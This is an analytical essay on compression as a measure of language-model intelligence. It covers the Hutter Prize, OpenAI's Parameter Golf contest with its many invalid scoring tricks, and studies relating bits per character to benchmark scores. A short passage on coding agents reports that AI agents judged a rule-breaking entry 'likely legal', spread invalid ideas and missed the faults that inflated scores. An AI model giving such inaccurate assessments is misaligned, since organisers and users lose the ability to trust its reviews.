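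Some of the 5% came from more computing, since the winners ran for about twice as long as phda9 and used more memory. One award was mainly for speed. In 2021 Byron Knoll submitted cmix-hp, which compressed the file to 113,712,798 bytes. *HKCP Time* (Hutter and Mahoney, 2021) recorded a decompression time of 54 hours, and Hutter judged the program too slow. Two years later Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix won €5,187 for improving the contest's record by 1%, even though its archive was 33,420 bytes larger than Knoll's.

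The winners since 2021 all use context mixing. Hundreds of small predictors each estimate the next bit from a different part of the preceding text, such as the last few letters or the last two words, and a mixer combines their estimates, learning how much weight to give each. Programmers get better compression by adding predictors, improving the mixer, or rewriting the file so that it is easier to predict.

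*fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024) describes changes of all three kinds. Some would help with most English text. The program reduces words to their stems, recognises types such as articles and conjunctions, and leaves some types out of the word history so that the remaining words are more informative. Each history can also hold up to 256 words, up from 64. Orav and Knoll credit the new word types with large improvements, but their description does not give each change's share of the 1.6%.

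Other parts are tailored to Wikipedia. *fx-cmix*, the previous winner, added contexts for wiki links, tables, columns and templates, so a predictor can use, for instance, a cell's position in a table. In fx2-cmix, the word histories also drop some words inside templates, links and tags. These rules would still work on new Wikipedia pages, but they would do little to help compress a novel.

The order of the articles is useful only for enwik9. A program that learns as it goes compresses an article about a French village better just after reading about another one, so the winners sort the articles by topic before compressing them. The name starlit stands for "sorting articles by similarity". For fx2-cmix, Orav and Knoll used a commercial language model, voyage-large-2-instruct, to turn each article into 1,024 numbers representing its content. They reduced these to a single number, sorted and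 grouped the articles by it, and moved image pages and some other types to the end by hand.

The file sizes and the run log that Orav and Knoll published make it possible to work out what these aids cost.

| Part of the entry | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Compressed text | 110,111,245 |
| Program code, counted twice | 280,664 |
| Dictionary of 44,515 words, counted twice | 200,176 |
| Order of the articles, counted once | 201,043 |
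| Total | 110,793,128 |

The code and the dictionary count twice because both the compressor and the decompressor contain them. The organisers intended this to discourage handmade tables. But the article order offsets its own size if it makes the archive just 0.18% smaller. Description length is a good defence against storing the text but a weak one against tuning, because a useful fact about the whole file can take very little space.

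Sorting is close to a pure case of causal Goodhart, because it makes the archive smaller without changing the predictor. Recognising that two articles are about similar things takes some intelligence, but the commercial model did this here, and its size isn't counted in the total.

### Does a lower score carry over to other text?

In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk on the contest, Fraser (2026) asks whether the programs learn syntax, meaning or "just formatting". Fraser suspects that recent entries overfit to enwik9, meaning that their gains on this file would not carry over to other text. The older PAQ8 programs, from which the winners descend, do not seem to have this problem.

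Mahoney lists scores for both enwik9 and enwik8, its first tenth, which allows a rough check of whether a lead on one file carries over to other text. With decompressors included, cmix-hp beats phda9 by 2.5% on enwik9 but does 6% worse on enwik8. Its larger decompressor probably explains only a small part of that deficit. phda9 may have been tuned to enwik8, on which its author had previously won the prize, or cmix-hp may have been tuned to enwik9. cmix-hp may also need more text to learn from. Still, because the two programs change places between a file and its own first tenth, a lead of 1% or 2% on that file is weak evidence of better compression on text in general.

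The contest's rules openly allow a program to be tuned to enwik9, even if it fails on every other file. Hutter argues that the largest gains will come from programs that learn regularities from the data, because nobody can write thousands of grammatical rules by hand as well as a program can learn them. He expects such programs to compress other text well too. Under the prize's limits, this forecast has been only moderately accurate. The mixers do learn, but people wrote the rules for templates, word types and article order. Nobody seems to have tested whether fx2-cmix can do anything useful that phda9 cannot.

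Critics also object that lossless compression uses bits on typing errors and formatting that a person would ignore. Hutter estimates that about a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and other markup, but describes the text as very clean. He replies that anyone with a good lossy compressor can make it lossless by adding a table of corrections, and that every entrant faces the same errors. He also says that noise can contain information. Someone who types y for z may be using a German keyboard, and a program that detects this has information about the writer.

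The practical reply works for ranking programs, because extra bytes that all of them need cancel out. The keyboard example supports the contest less well. It shows that an apparent error can be meaningful, but the critics question how much of a 1% gain comes from modeling meaning.

### The programs that the limits exclude

Mahoney's benchmark sets no limits on hardware and offers no money. In March 2026 its two best programs were nncp (a Transformer by Bellard) and cmix.

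| Program | Total bytes on the benchmark | Smaller than fx2-cmix by |
|---|---|---|
| fx2-cmix | 110,351,665 | |
| cmix v21 | 108,244,767 | 1.9% |
| nncp v3.2 | 107,261,318 | 2.8% |
| tufazip | 105,388,353 | 4.5% |

The benchmark leaves out the compressor, so its total for fx2-cmix is lower than the prize's. None of the other three programs qualifies for the prize. In Mahoney's list, cmix takes 173 hours and 31 GB of memory. The listed run of nncp took 67 hours, and Bellard ran an earlier version on a GPU. Hutter considers nncp too slow. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs for about a week to compress the file and about another week to decompress it. Tufazip took second place in September 2026. By late November a dozen programs could beat it, all of which combined several methods rather than relying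 on a neural network alone.

These results support Hutter's forecast more than the prize-winning programs do. With enough computing power, a network that finds regularities on its own beats the handmade contexts of fx2-cmix. The results also show how much the prize's ranking depends on the time limit.

Online training avoids the cost of the weights, but it cannot bring in knowledge from outside the file. A model that arrives with such knowledge has to pay for it. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the essayist Gwern works out what this means for large models. Suppose one model is 1 TB larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. The extra terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so the larger model breaks even after

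8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 0.01 bits per byte = 8 × 10^14 bytes = 800 TB

of text. On enwik9 it would save 1.25 MB and cost a terabyte. In fact, even a perfect predictor could save no more than the 110 MB that the current archive takes up, so an entry that includes more than about 110 MB of weights can never win.

Gwern writes that a model like GPT-5 is "stupider than a cat" by the prize's measure, which counts a model's weights. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, needed 0.664 bits per byte on enwik9, or 83 MB in total, far less than any entry. At two bytes each, its weights would add 140 GB.

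That ranking is plainly wrong as a ranking of intelligence because the test is too short. A large model stores information about Python, French law and much else that enwik9 hardly covers, and all of it counts toward the total. The same rule would be fair to the model if the test were 800 TB of varied text. Leaving out the program's size would also lower the model's score, but then the 1 GB decompressor would win again.

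When asked to allow outside knowledge, Hutter replies that Wikipedia already contains enough, and that a clever program could build its own database of facts from the text. He adds that if this proved impossible, enwik9 would not be a representative sample of human knowledge, and the contest should use a larger one. Developers have since made their models far more capable by training them on thousands of times more text, which seems a good reason to think the file is too small.

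### Cheap hardware and new ideas

The contest limits hardware because Hutter wants to reward ideas. With unlimited computing, an entrant could in principle find the best compressor by trying every possible program. The limits also keep the contest open to people with little money. One successful entrant had to cycle seven or eight kilometres to reach a computer with 512 MB of memory. Hutter calculates that if 5,000 people each spent €100 on more memory to take part, together they would spend as much as the entire prize fund.

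A penalty for slowness could replace the fixed time limit, but the standard theoretical penalty is one bit for each doubling of running time. A program that takes 30 days would then be penalized only 21 bits more than one that takes a second, a difference of less than three bytes.

The ban on GPUs is also meant to give a fairer chance to methods that don't suit them. GPUs are fast at doing the same operation on many numbers at once, which gives an advantage to methods that work this way. A better method that works differently might look like a failure if it were judged on a GPU rather than an ordinary processor.

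This is a reasonable way to look for neglected ideas, and it has produced some impressive engineering. *cmix-obias*, a 2026 entry built on fx2-cmix, made the program 76% faster and used the time saved to run a larger neural network within the same limit. But Gwern objects that modern AI has advanced mostly through large models, large collections of text and heavy computing, all of which the rules exclude. Gwern also argues that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream research in twenty years, and that its most lasting contribution may be enwik8 and enwik9, which researchers adopted as convenient test files. Gwern would replace the prize with a contest to predict future changes to Wikipedia.

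The objection does not refute the link between compression and intelligence, because a measure can be accurate without influencing anyone. But it does count against the contest, because Hutter's stated purpose was to encourage work that leads to general AI. So far, mainstream AI has mostly influenced the contest instead. nncp and tufazip use the Transformer, which came from mainstream AI, and fx2-cmix uses an article order produced with the help of a commercial language model.

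## OpenAI's Parameter Golf: a public contest on bits per byte

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest to train the language model with the lowest BPB within tight limits on size and time. It drew more than 2,000 entries in about six weeks, and participants argued over them in public, so there is an unusually full record of how people lowered the score. The Hutter Prize, by comparison, has had four winners since 2021.

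According to Mintlify's guide *What is Parameter Golf?*, the contest ran from 18 March to 30 April, and participants had to fit a model's code and compressed weights into 16,000,000 bytes. Training could take at most ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. The score was the model's BPB on a fixed set of held-out pages from FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web text. Parameter Golf only capped the size of the program, whereas the Hutter Prize adds it to the score.

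Participants submitted entries as GitHub pull requests, which are public proposals to change a project's code, and titled many of them *Record*. Anyone could copy anyone else's code. Participants also had the validation text and calculated their own scores.

OpenAI's baseline model scored 1.2244 BPB. According to Paudel and Sheshappanavar, the best verified score fell to 1.12 in the first six days, to 1.064 by 22 April and to 1.058 by the deadline. OpenAI later accepted an entry from 1 May that scored 1.0565.

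### Where the gains came from

A participant could lower the score by building a better model, using the 16 MB better, or changing how the score was measured.

One way to build a better model was to run some of its layers repeatedly. *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, an account by the participant leon2k2k2k, describes a late model with 11 layers that ran three of them three times each, giving 17 steps of processing without adding any weights. Participants also enlarged the vocabulary and used a running average of the weights instead of their final values.

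Participants saved bytes mainly by storing each weight less precisely. Going from eight bits per weight to six freed about 4 MB, which they used to add two layers and make the layers wider. Rounding the weights makes predictions worse, so many entries used GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate each time it rounds one.

The largest gain from changing only the scoring came from a sliding window. The baseline's scorer cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the first token in a block had no context and the average token had about 512 tokens. The sliding window moved forward 64 tokens at a time and scored only the new ones, each with at least 960 tokens of context. This took 16 times as many runs of the model. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that it lowered BPB by 0.032 with the model unchanged.

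This gain is legitimate, because the model could already use the longer context. But the 0.032 is about a fifth of the total drop from 1.2244 to 1.0565, and it came without the model learning anything new.

Another gain came from test-time training, in which the model keeps learning while it is taking the test. A late entry by simon-marcus (2026), in *Corrected*, gives the average score of three training runs at each stage:

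| Stage | BPB |
|---|---|
| After training | 1.0602 |
| After rounding the weights | 1.0685 |
| After test-time training | 1.0570 |

The last step lowered the score by 0.0115 BPB, including a very small gain from an extra predictor. Together with the sliding window's gain, that is about 0.044 BPB, roughly a quarter of the contest's total improvement. The sum is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different models.

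### Learning during the test

OpenAI let models train on test text only after they had scored it. A model first scores a stretch of a document with its current weights, and that score is final. It then trains on that stretch and uses the updated weights to score the next one. In one entry that OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* praises, this training changed only a small set of added weights, and the program reset them at the end of each document. Later entries also trained the main weights on documents they had already scored.

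As with tufazip's online training, this order is legitimate because a decompressor could follow it too.

The contest started without complete rules on such methods. According to leon2k2k2k, participants agreed on four conditions in a discussion on the contest's GitHub page:

1. The probability of a token may depend only on the tokens before it.
2. The probabilities of all possible tokens must sum to one.
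3. The program must score a stretch of text before training on it.
4. The program must score each token exactly once.

All four conditions follow from the limits of a decompressor, which does not have the next token and cannot redo its prediction for a token it has already decoded. If OpenAI had required each entry to produce a compressed file and restore the text from it, entries that broke these conditions would have failed automatically. However, calculating a score is much faster than decoding, because the scorer already has the whole text and can process many tokens at once.

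The entry *Record* (aamodbhatt, 2026) shows how much scoring text a second time can lower the reported BPB. As the program went through the text, it built a table of which tokens had followed which short sequences, then rescored the early parts with the fuller table. The claimed score was 0.118 BPB, while the same models scored about 1.16 in the standard test. The maintainer valerio-oai closed the entry because its second pass scored tokens it had already trained on.

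A technique called SLOT broke the third condition. It kept the model's weights fixed and tuned a small set of corrections on each stretch of text, then scored that same stretch. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio used it to reach 0.7406 BPB and calculated that it was fitting 1,536 numbers to 96 tokens. Maio then built a valid version that tuned the corrections only on text it had already scored. Maio calls the result an improvement of 0.017, but the published scores are 1.1775 with the valid version and 1.1602 without it, so it made the score worse by about that much.

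### Lowercasing the text

In April, mikeapedia claimed 1.0668 BPB in *Record*, using a tokenizer that converted both the training and validation text to lower case. The vocabulary no longer needed separate tokens for "the" and "The", and the model no longer had to predict capitals. Other participants objected that removing the capitals made the test itself easier.

The participant samacqua estimated the effect by assuming that 5% of the roughly 40 million validation tokens involve a capital, and that lowercasing doubles the probability of the right token in each case. Doubling a probability saves one bit, so the total saving would be 2 million bits, or 0.013 BPB over 150 million bytes. That is slightly more than the 0.0116 improvement mikeapedia had reported. Mikeapedia replied that models already predict most capitals correctly, and put the effect at 0.004 to 0.010.

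Mikeapedia's main defence was that every entry already altered the text. The standard tokenizer software turned ½ into 1/2 and line breaks into spaces, and nobody had objected. This is a fair point, but samacqua noted that someone could go further and turn every character into "a", which would make prediction trivial. Scores are comparable only if everyone predicts the same text, and the standard alterations applied to everyone. According to leon2k2k2k, the organisers ruled lowercasing invalid.

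A later tokenizer, CaseOps, kept the benefit without losing the capitals. It put a marker before a lowercased word to record that the original began with a capital or was all capitals. The model had to predict the markers too, and the scorer divided the total bits by the number of bytes in the original text. OpenAI lists CaseOps among the contest's most creative ideas.

Counting errors lowered the reported BPB of some tokenizers. A participant's notes linked to mikeapedia's entry describe one program that counted spaces twice. This overstated the text's length by about 14%, so a true score of 1.16 to 1.18 was reported as 1.017. Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?* warns that such errors lead to disqualification.

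### Helpers with impossible probabilities

Many participants added an n-gram helper, a table that records which token followed each short sequence earlier in the text. When a sequence appears again, the program raises the probability of the token that followed it before and lowers the others so that all the probabilities still sum to one.

In *Record*, abaybektursun's (2026) entry had a subtle fault in its helper. One part of the helper suggested word endings, but the code first checked whether the token it was about to predict was a word ending. If the token started a new word, the helper made no suggestion.

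Suppose that after "play" the model gives 0.5 to the ending "ed" and 0.5 to the new word "the". The helper suggests "ed" and triples its weight:

| Next token | Without the helper | With a valid helper | With the faulty helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ed" | 0.5, 1 bit | 0.75, 0.42 bits | 0.75, 0.42 bits |
| "the" | 0.5, 1 bit | 0.25, 2 bits | 0.5, 1 bit |
| Sum of probabilities | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

A valid helper worsens the score when it makes a bad suggestion and "the" comes next. The faulty one never does, because it uses the answer to decide whether to make a suggestion. After another participant, Gusanidas, spotted the fault, abaybektursun removed the affected parts. The helper's gain fell from 0.0029 BPB to 0.00014, so about 95% of it had come from looking ahead. *Record* (dexhunter, 2026) used only the valid part, and OpenAI accepted that entry.

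A second group of entries mixed the language model with PPM, the older method used by ppmonstr, which is based on counts of short strings. PPM predicts bytes and the language model predicts tokens, so the entries split each token's probability across its bytes. If a token had n bytes and probability p, each byte got the value p^(1/n). These values multiply back to p, so the score is correct without PPM. Mixing in PPM makes it incorrect, as leon2k2k2k explains in *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, crediting the argument to the participant sharpobject.

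If four two-byte tokens all start with the same byte and each has probability 0.25, the first byte is certain, so its probability should be 1. The formula instead gives it the square root of 0.25, or 0.5, for each token, which adds up to 2.

Each of the four tokens should add 2 bits to the score: 0 for the first byte, which is certain, and 2 for the second, which identifies the token. The formula instead assigns 1 bit to each byte. Now suppose PPM also predicts the first byte with certainty, and the program uses PPM's prediction whenever PPM is certain. The first byte then adds 0 bits and the second still adds 1, so each token adds only 1 bit in total. But there are only two one-bit codes, 0 and 1, so they cannot represent four different tokens.

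The correct method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that are still possible, given the bytes so far. Leon2k2k2k scored one model both ways, with the same PPM settings:

| Method | BPB |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1.08335 |
| With PPM, invalid formula | 1.03242 |
| With PPM, correct probabilities | 1.12144 |

An apparent gain of 0.051 became a loss of 0.038. Entries that used the invalid formula had reported scores from 0.90 to 1.014.

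Arithmetic errors produced even larger claims in March. Idan3011 (2026), in *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU*, first reported 0.2722 BPB. The helper behind that score calculated a probability only for the token that occurred and never checked that the probabilities of all the tokens summed to one. With proper normalisation, the score was between about 1.23 and 1.51, worse than OpenAI's baseline. OpenAI's *Pull requests*, a list of entries on 27 March, includes a claim of 0.00000035 BPB, a rate at which the entire validation text of about 150 million bytes would fit into seven bytes.

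### Validation documents in the training data

The most convincing invalid scores came on the last day of the contest and did not depend on unusual arithmetic. According to leon2k2k2k, the validation set was the first 50,000 documents of the collection, so training should have started after them. But the script that prepared data for CaseOps held out only 10,000 documents by default. Anyone who used that default trained on the other 40,000, or 80% of the validation set.

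Several entries then reported scores as low as 1.043, when the best valid score was 1.0576. Most of the entrants had copied the script from earlier entries without noticing the error. The participant who submitted the 1.043 entry had found and fixed it eight days before, but it accidentally came back the same day. The organisers disqualified the affected entries. In the pull request by simon-marcus, the maintainer names 1.0565 as the score to beat, which fits this account.

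The leak lowered scores by only about 0.015 bits per byte, probably because a 16 MB model can't memorise much of 40,000 documents in ten minutes of training. To other entrants, an improvement of that size looks like the result of a good idea, whereas a claimed score of 0.00000035 is obviously false.

### Did n-gram helpers work?

Paudel and Sheshappanavar judge n-gram helpers much more favourably than leon2k2k2k does. They conclude that n-gram backoff, a helper that tries long sequences first and then shorter ones, improved even strong entries. They collected 1,430 entries with usable scores and compared the average BPB of entries that used a technique with the average of those that did not. Most techniques looked good in this comparison because later entries used them, so the researchers repeated it among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10. Almost every advantage disappeared. The clear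 exception was n-gram backoff, which kept an advantage of 0.080 BPB, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.10.

Their own figures make this hard to accept. Every entry in the second comparison scored below 1.10, so with an advantage of 0.080, the entries with n-gram backoff must have averaged below 1.02. OpenAI never verified a score under 1.0565, so the advantage must come largely from scores that nobody had confirmed, in a range where many entries were invalid.

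Paudel and Sheshappanavar took only 61 of their scores from OpenAI's verified leaderboard, and most of the rest from files that participants had filled in themselves. They excluded 48 scores below 0.9 as probable leaks, but that cut-off would miss both the real leak, at about 1.04, and the invalid PPM entries between 0.90 and 1.014. Their collection can show which techniques go together with low reported scores, but not whether those scores are valid. They also say that only controlled reruns could establish what causes a gain.

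Leon2k2k2k, who had submitted one of the PPM entries and so had reason to hope for the opposite result, ran a controlled comparison. Changing only the scoring formula turned the gain into a loss, which is strong evidence that the formula produced the gain. But the comparison used only one model and one set of PPM settings, which participants had chosen under the invalid formula. Better settings might have reduced the loss or even produced a slight gain. Leon2k2k2k argues that PPM has little to add because it predicts the same easy text that the language model already predicts well. The 0.00014 gain from abaybektursun's corrected helper suggests that a valid n-gram helper can add something, though hundreds of times less than 0.080.

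### Coding agents and reviewers

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of participants mentioned using AI coding agents. Agents made it easy to try ideas, and many entries were small changes to a leading one. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied its idea and kept developing it.

The repository contains some evidence of this. On the day aamodbhatt submitted the two-pass entry, notes from another participant's session with the coding agent Claude Code described the entry's method as "likely legal" and listed n-gram work as a higher priority than improving the model. The maintainer soon closed the entry. A third participant, in notes written with Claude, then recorded that the organiser had closed all three entries they were building on, and switched to accepted ones. Both sets of notes appear on the page for aamodbhatt's entry.

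Agents were not reliable reviewers either. Maio asked seven AI models to check an entry that used SLOT. All seven found the same three bugs but, by Maio's account, missed the fault that made the entry invalid. Fixing the bugs made the score slightly worse, 0.9480 instead of 0.9462, so Maio concluded that the models were wrong. That conclusion is risky because the score itself was faulty.

Hundreds of entries arrived on some days, too many for OpenAI's staff to read, so they built a bot based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to flag entries for human review. OpenAI reports that it judged and reproduced every entry on its record leaderboard. Participants found many of the faults first, because all the code was public. After the deadline, for example, simon-marcus accidentally restored the look-ahead fault that abaybektursun had removed weeks earlier. codemath3000 pointed this out, and the correction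 raised the score from 1.0560 to 1.0570.

Reviewing entries cannot remove luck from the rankings. cocohearts (2026), who maintained the leaderboard, accepted a new record if its p-value against the previous one was below 0.25. An entry that is no better than the record will pass such a test about one time in four. The corrected entry by simon-marcus finished 0.0005 BPB behind the final record, but its three training runs differed by up to 0.0025 BPB.

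Hardware and software also affected scores. Maio rented supposedly identical machines and found that one got through 2.4 times as much text as another in ten minutes of training. A newer version of PyTorch worsened abaybektursun's score by 0.0042 BPB.

### What a model at 1.06 BPB cannot do

The valid improvements did make the models write better. leon2k2k2k gave the same prompts to the baseline and to a model close to the final record:

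| Prompt | Baseline, 1.22 BPB | Later model, 1.06 BPB |
|---|---|---|
| A man's car insurance has been cancelled, which is a problem for… | Invented words, then a long run of the letter y | "the estate's creditors who need to work out a payment" |
| The ingredients of a chocolate cake | "you need to have an infinite wooden cake" | Flour, milk and sugar, then instructions for cupcakes |
| 15 multiplied by 13 | Counts upwards from 1 to about 20 | Repeats "1000" |

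The later model writes mostly grammatical English and stays near the subject, but it still doesn't work out that 15 times 13 is 195. These models had only been trained to predict web pages, so there was little reason to expect them to answer a question. Even so, neither output contains any sign of multiplication.

Three models by abaybektursun continued a news story about a living man whose insurance company had declared him dead. The model at 1.11 BPB drifted into nonsense about the car industry, and the one at 1.10 repeated itself. The one at 1.08 wrote a coherent opening, then reported the man's death at age 73 and added that "he was still alive". Its opening matches the real article almost word for word, including the name on an envelope. A 16 MB model is unlikely to produce such a match by chance, so its training data may have included a copy of the story. Examples chosen by participants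 are weak evidence in any case, and the contest scored only BPB.

The score gave participants very little reason to work on arithmetic. A model that expects a three-digit number but can't predict which one needs about ten bits to encode "195". Learning to multiply would save those ten bits each time such a multiplication appeared in the text. The last record beat the previous one by about 0.0011 BPB, or about 160,000 bits over the whole validation text. A model would have to get about 16,000 such multiplications right to save as many bits.

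## The study that found benchmark scores linear in compression

The entrants in Parameter Golf built tiny models to win on a single score. Most language model developers want general ability instead, and nobody pays them for a low BPC. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested whether compression tracks ability among these general-purpose models, and their study is still the main evidence that it does. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), for example, cites it as a reason to treat compression as a useful measure of intelligence.

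Huang and colleagues took 31 public models from many organisations. To measure compression, they collected three bodies of text from between June and October 2023, so recent that the models were unlikely to have trained on them, and calculated each model's BPC. To measure intelligence, they averaged scores on 12 benchmarks. They matched each body of text to benchmarks for a related skill:

| Skill | Text | Benchmarks | Correlation | Average error |
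|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | Five, including TriviaQA (trivia) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code from GitHub, mainly Python | Three, including HumanEval (short programs) | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of research papers | Four, including GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH | −0.953 | 3.1 points |
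| Overall | Average BPC of the three | All 12 | −0.93 | 3.1 points |

If the correlation were −1, every model would lie exactly on a downward-sloping line. The average error (strictly, the root mean square) is the typical distance between a model's score and the line. On the knowledge benchmarks, the published figures imply that a fall of 0.01 bits per character goes with a rise of about 1.4 points in the benchmark score. Huang and colleagues call the linear relation a "universal principle" because it held across different tokenizers, training data and network designs.

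The line is much less informative about models with similar compression scores. Mistral-7b compresses the web pages to 0.605 BPC and Llama-2-7b to 0.612, which implies a gap of one point on the knowledge benchmarks, but the actual gap is six. Among the eight models below 0.58 BPC, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only −0.59. Correlations usually weaken over a narrower range, because the differences between models shrink while the scatter stays about the same. But people mostly need a measure to choose between close competitors, since they can already tell a good model from a poor one.

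### What the result depends on

BPC tracks benchmark scores most closely when the text matches the skill being tested. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with BPC on web pages, or knowledge scores with BPC on code, the relation was much weaker. Even a slight mismatch made a difference, as MMLU scores correlated with BPC at −0.890 on web pages and at −0.930 on a small collection of textbooks, which are closer to exam questions. For a task that involved writing programs to solve GSM8K problems, BPC on a mixture of code and mathematics papers tracked scores more closely than BPC on either alone. The study therefore supports using a separate BPC score for each skill, and someone has to choose the right text for each.

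The study covers only base models, because post-training changes a model's probabilities for ordinary text. It also covers only short contexts. Huang and colleagues gave every model a window of 1,900 tokens, long enough for all the benchmarks, so that models capable of handling longer contexts would have no advantage. They warn that the relation may not hold for poorly trained models that have not yet acquired the abilities being tested.

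The researchers also left three of Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit. To check for contamination, they looked at the 20% of tokens in each benchmark question that a model had rated least likely. If a model predicts even these tokens well, it has probably seen the question before. The Qwen models predicted them unusually well on GSM8K and MATH, which suggested that their training data included practice problems from both benchmarks and perhaps test problems from MATH.

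This exclusion is defensible because the evidence for it does not come from the models' distance from the line, but it also strengthens the correlation from −0.89 to −0.95. The three models score between about 9 and 15 points above the line fitted to the others. In coding, the DeepSeek-Coder models also scored consistently above the line. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek-Coder models had trained on private data resembling the benchmarks, but they had no way to check and kept them in.

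### Practising for the test

A model can also score above the line without having seen any test question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examine "training on the test task", in which developers use their knowledge of the benchmarks to choose training data, for instance by including many questions and answers in the format of an exam. The three researchers don't consider this cheating, but it makes models hard to compare.

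The researchers tested 56 base models. For the same amount of training compute (the number of calculations used in training), models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. They also reproduced the gaps by giving the extra training to only some of the older models.

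Much of the MMLU gap came from the format. In the usual version a model sees four options and picks a letter. In the "cloze" version it sees only the question, and its answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. In the cloze version the newer models had no significant lead, so they were probably better at multiple choice without knowing more. Huang and colleagues had chosen the cloze version for their main result because they worried about this problem. Some of their figures show how much the choice matters:

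| Model | BPC on web pages | MMLU, options hidden | MMLU, options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7b | 0.649 | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| Yi-6b | 0.638 | 45.8 | 64.0 |
| Yi-34b | 0.572 | 55.0 | 76.4 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.527 | 54.6 | 69.4 |

Falcon-7b and Yi-6b have almost the same bits per character (BPC). On MMLU, Yi-6b leads by 4 points when the answer options are hidden and by 36 when they are shown. Falcon-7b does barely better than guessing when the options are shown. The correlation between MMLU and BPC was also markedly weaker in that setting.

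Judging benchmarks by BPC risks circular reasoning. If a model scores above the line, either the benchmark overstates its ability or BPC understates it, and someone who already trusts BPC will always blame the benchmark. For multiple choice, the cloze results are independent evidence that the benchmark is at fault. The case is less clear for GSM8K, because a model that was trained on thousands of word problems and can now solve new ones has acquired a real skill, even if other models could acquire it just as easily. BPC on research papers seems to be a better guide to how well a model could do after equal training on a task than to how well it can do now.

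### A straight line or a curve

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding part of the study with newer models. Using the original set-up, which tested only Python code completion, they found no clear relation between BPC and scores.

They then changed most of the set-up. Their new benchmark collection covered several programming languages and four tasks: writing code, explaining it, predicting what it does and repairing it. They measured BPC on 17 million characters of code in nine languages, from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. They also briefly trained every model on answer format, a step they call Format Annealing. The training used 4,995 examples and ended once no more than about 1% of a model's answers to a set of Python problems were empty. On those problems, the number of empty answers from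 one small model, StarCoder2-3B, fell from 136 to one.

With these changes a strong relation returned, but it was logarithmic:

log(score) = a − b × BPC

The correlation between BPC and the logarithm of the combined score was −0.956. On this curve, equal falls in BPC multiply the score by the same factor, instead of adding the same number of points as on a straight line. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study covered only one end of the curve, where it looks straight.

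Suppose a score doubles whenever BPC falls by 0.1, from 10 points at 0.50 BPC to 20 at 0.40, 40 at 0.30 and 80 at 0.20. The table compares this curve with two straight lines, one joining the ends of a short stretch of the curve and the other joining the ends of a long stretch.

| Stretch of BPC | Scores at the ends | Midpoint on the curve | Midpoint on the line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.25 | 40.0 and 56.6 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 0.7 |
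| 0.50 to 0.20 | 10.0 and 80.0 | 28.3 | 45.0 | 16.7 |

When models' scores typically fall three or four points from the line, a bend of 16.7 points would be obvious, but nobody would notice one of 0.7 points.

This explanation is only partly convincing for the 2024 coding results, which cover a fairly long range, with BPC falling from 0.393 to 0.225 and scores rising from 8.5 to 52. BPC has the same correlation, −0.94, with the score and with the logarithm of the score, so a curve fits these results about as well as a line. Xuyang and colleagues prefer the curve partly because its error on their own data was 0.057, against 0.115 for the line, but these errors seem to be in different units, one in logarithms and the other in scores. Neither shape can hold everywhere, because the doubling curve in the example would pass 100% just below 0.17 BPC, and a straight line would eventually pass it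 too.

The failure on the original set-up matters more than the shape of the relation. Xuyang and colleagues changed the models, the benchmarks, the text and the training before they found a relation again, so it isn't clear which change restored it. The relation was also weaker within each of the four tasks than for the combined score, and weaker for the database language SQL than for Python. McEval, a benchmark of many programming languages, hardly fitted the relation. OpenCoder's model with 1.5 billion weights beat its model with 8 billion there, purely because of its results in C and C++.

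### Tests on other and newer models

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ran a broader test of 61 models, with up to 14 billion weights each, on 24 benchmarks. They measured bits per byte (BPB) on Wikipedia, StackExchange and research papers, using only text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. They then compared the ranking by average BPB with the ranking by average benchmark score, leaving out Google's Gemma models because the software measured their BPB unreliably.

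The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. For the models as released, τ was 0.55, which means the rankings agreed on about 78% of pairs. After the researchers gave every model the same training for each test, τ rose to 0.84, or agreement on 92% of pairs. For base models, even BPB measured before this training predicted benchmark scores after it well, with an average τ of 0.78.

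This supports the idea that BPC measures potential. However, the relevant figure for comparing released models without retraining them is 0.55, which looks much weaker than Huang and colleagues' −0.93. The two numbers are different statistics, and the newer sample included many models that had been through post-training, so the drop doesn't mean that the original relation no longer holds.

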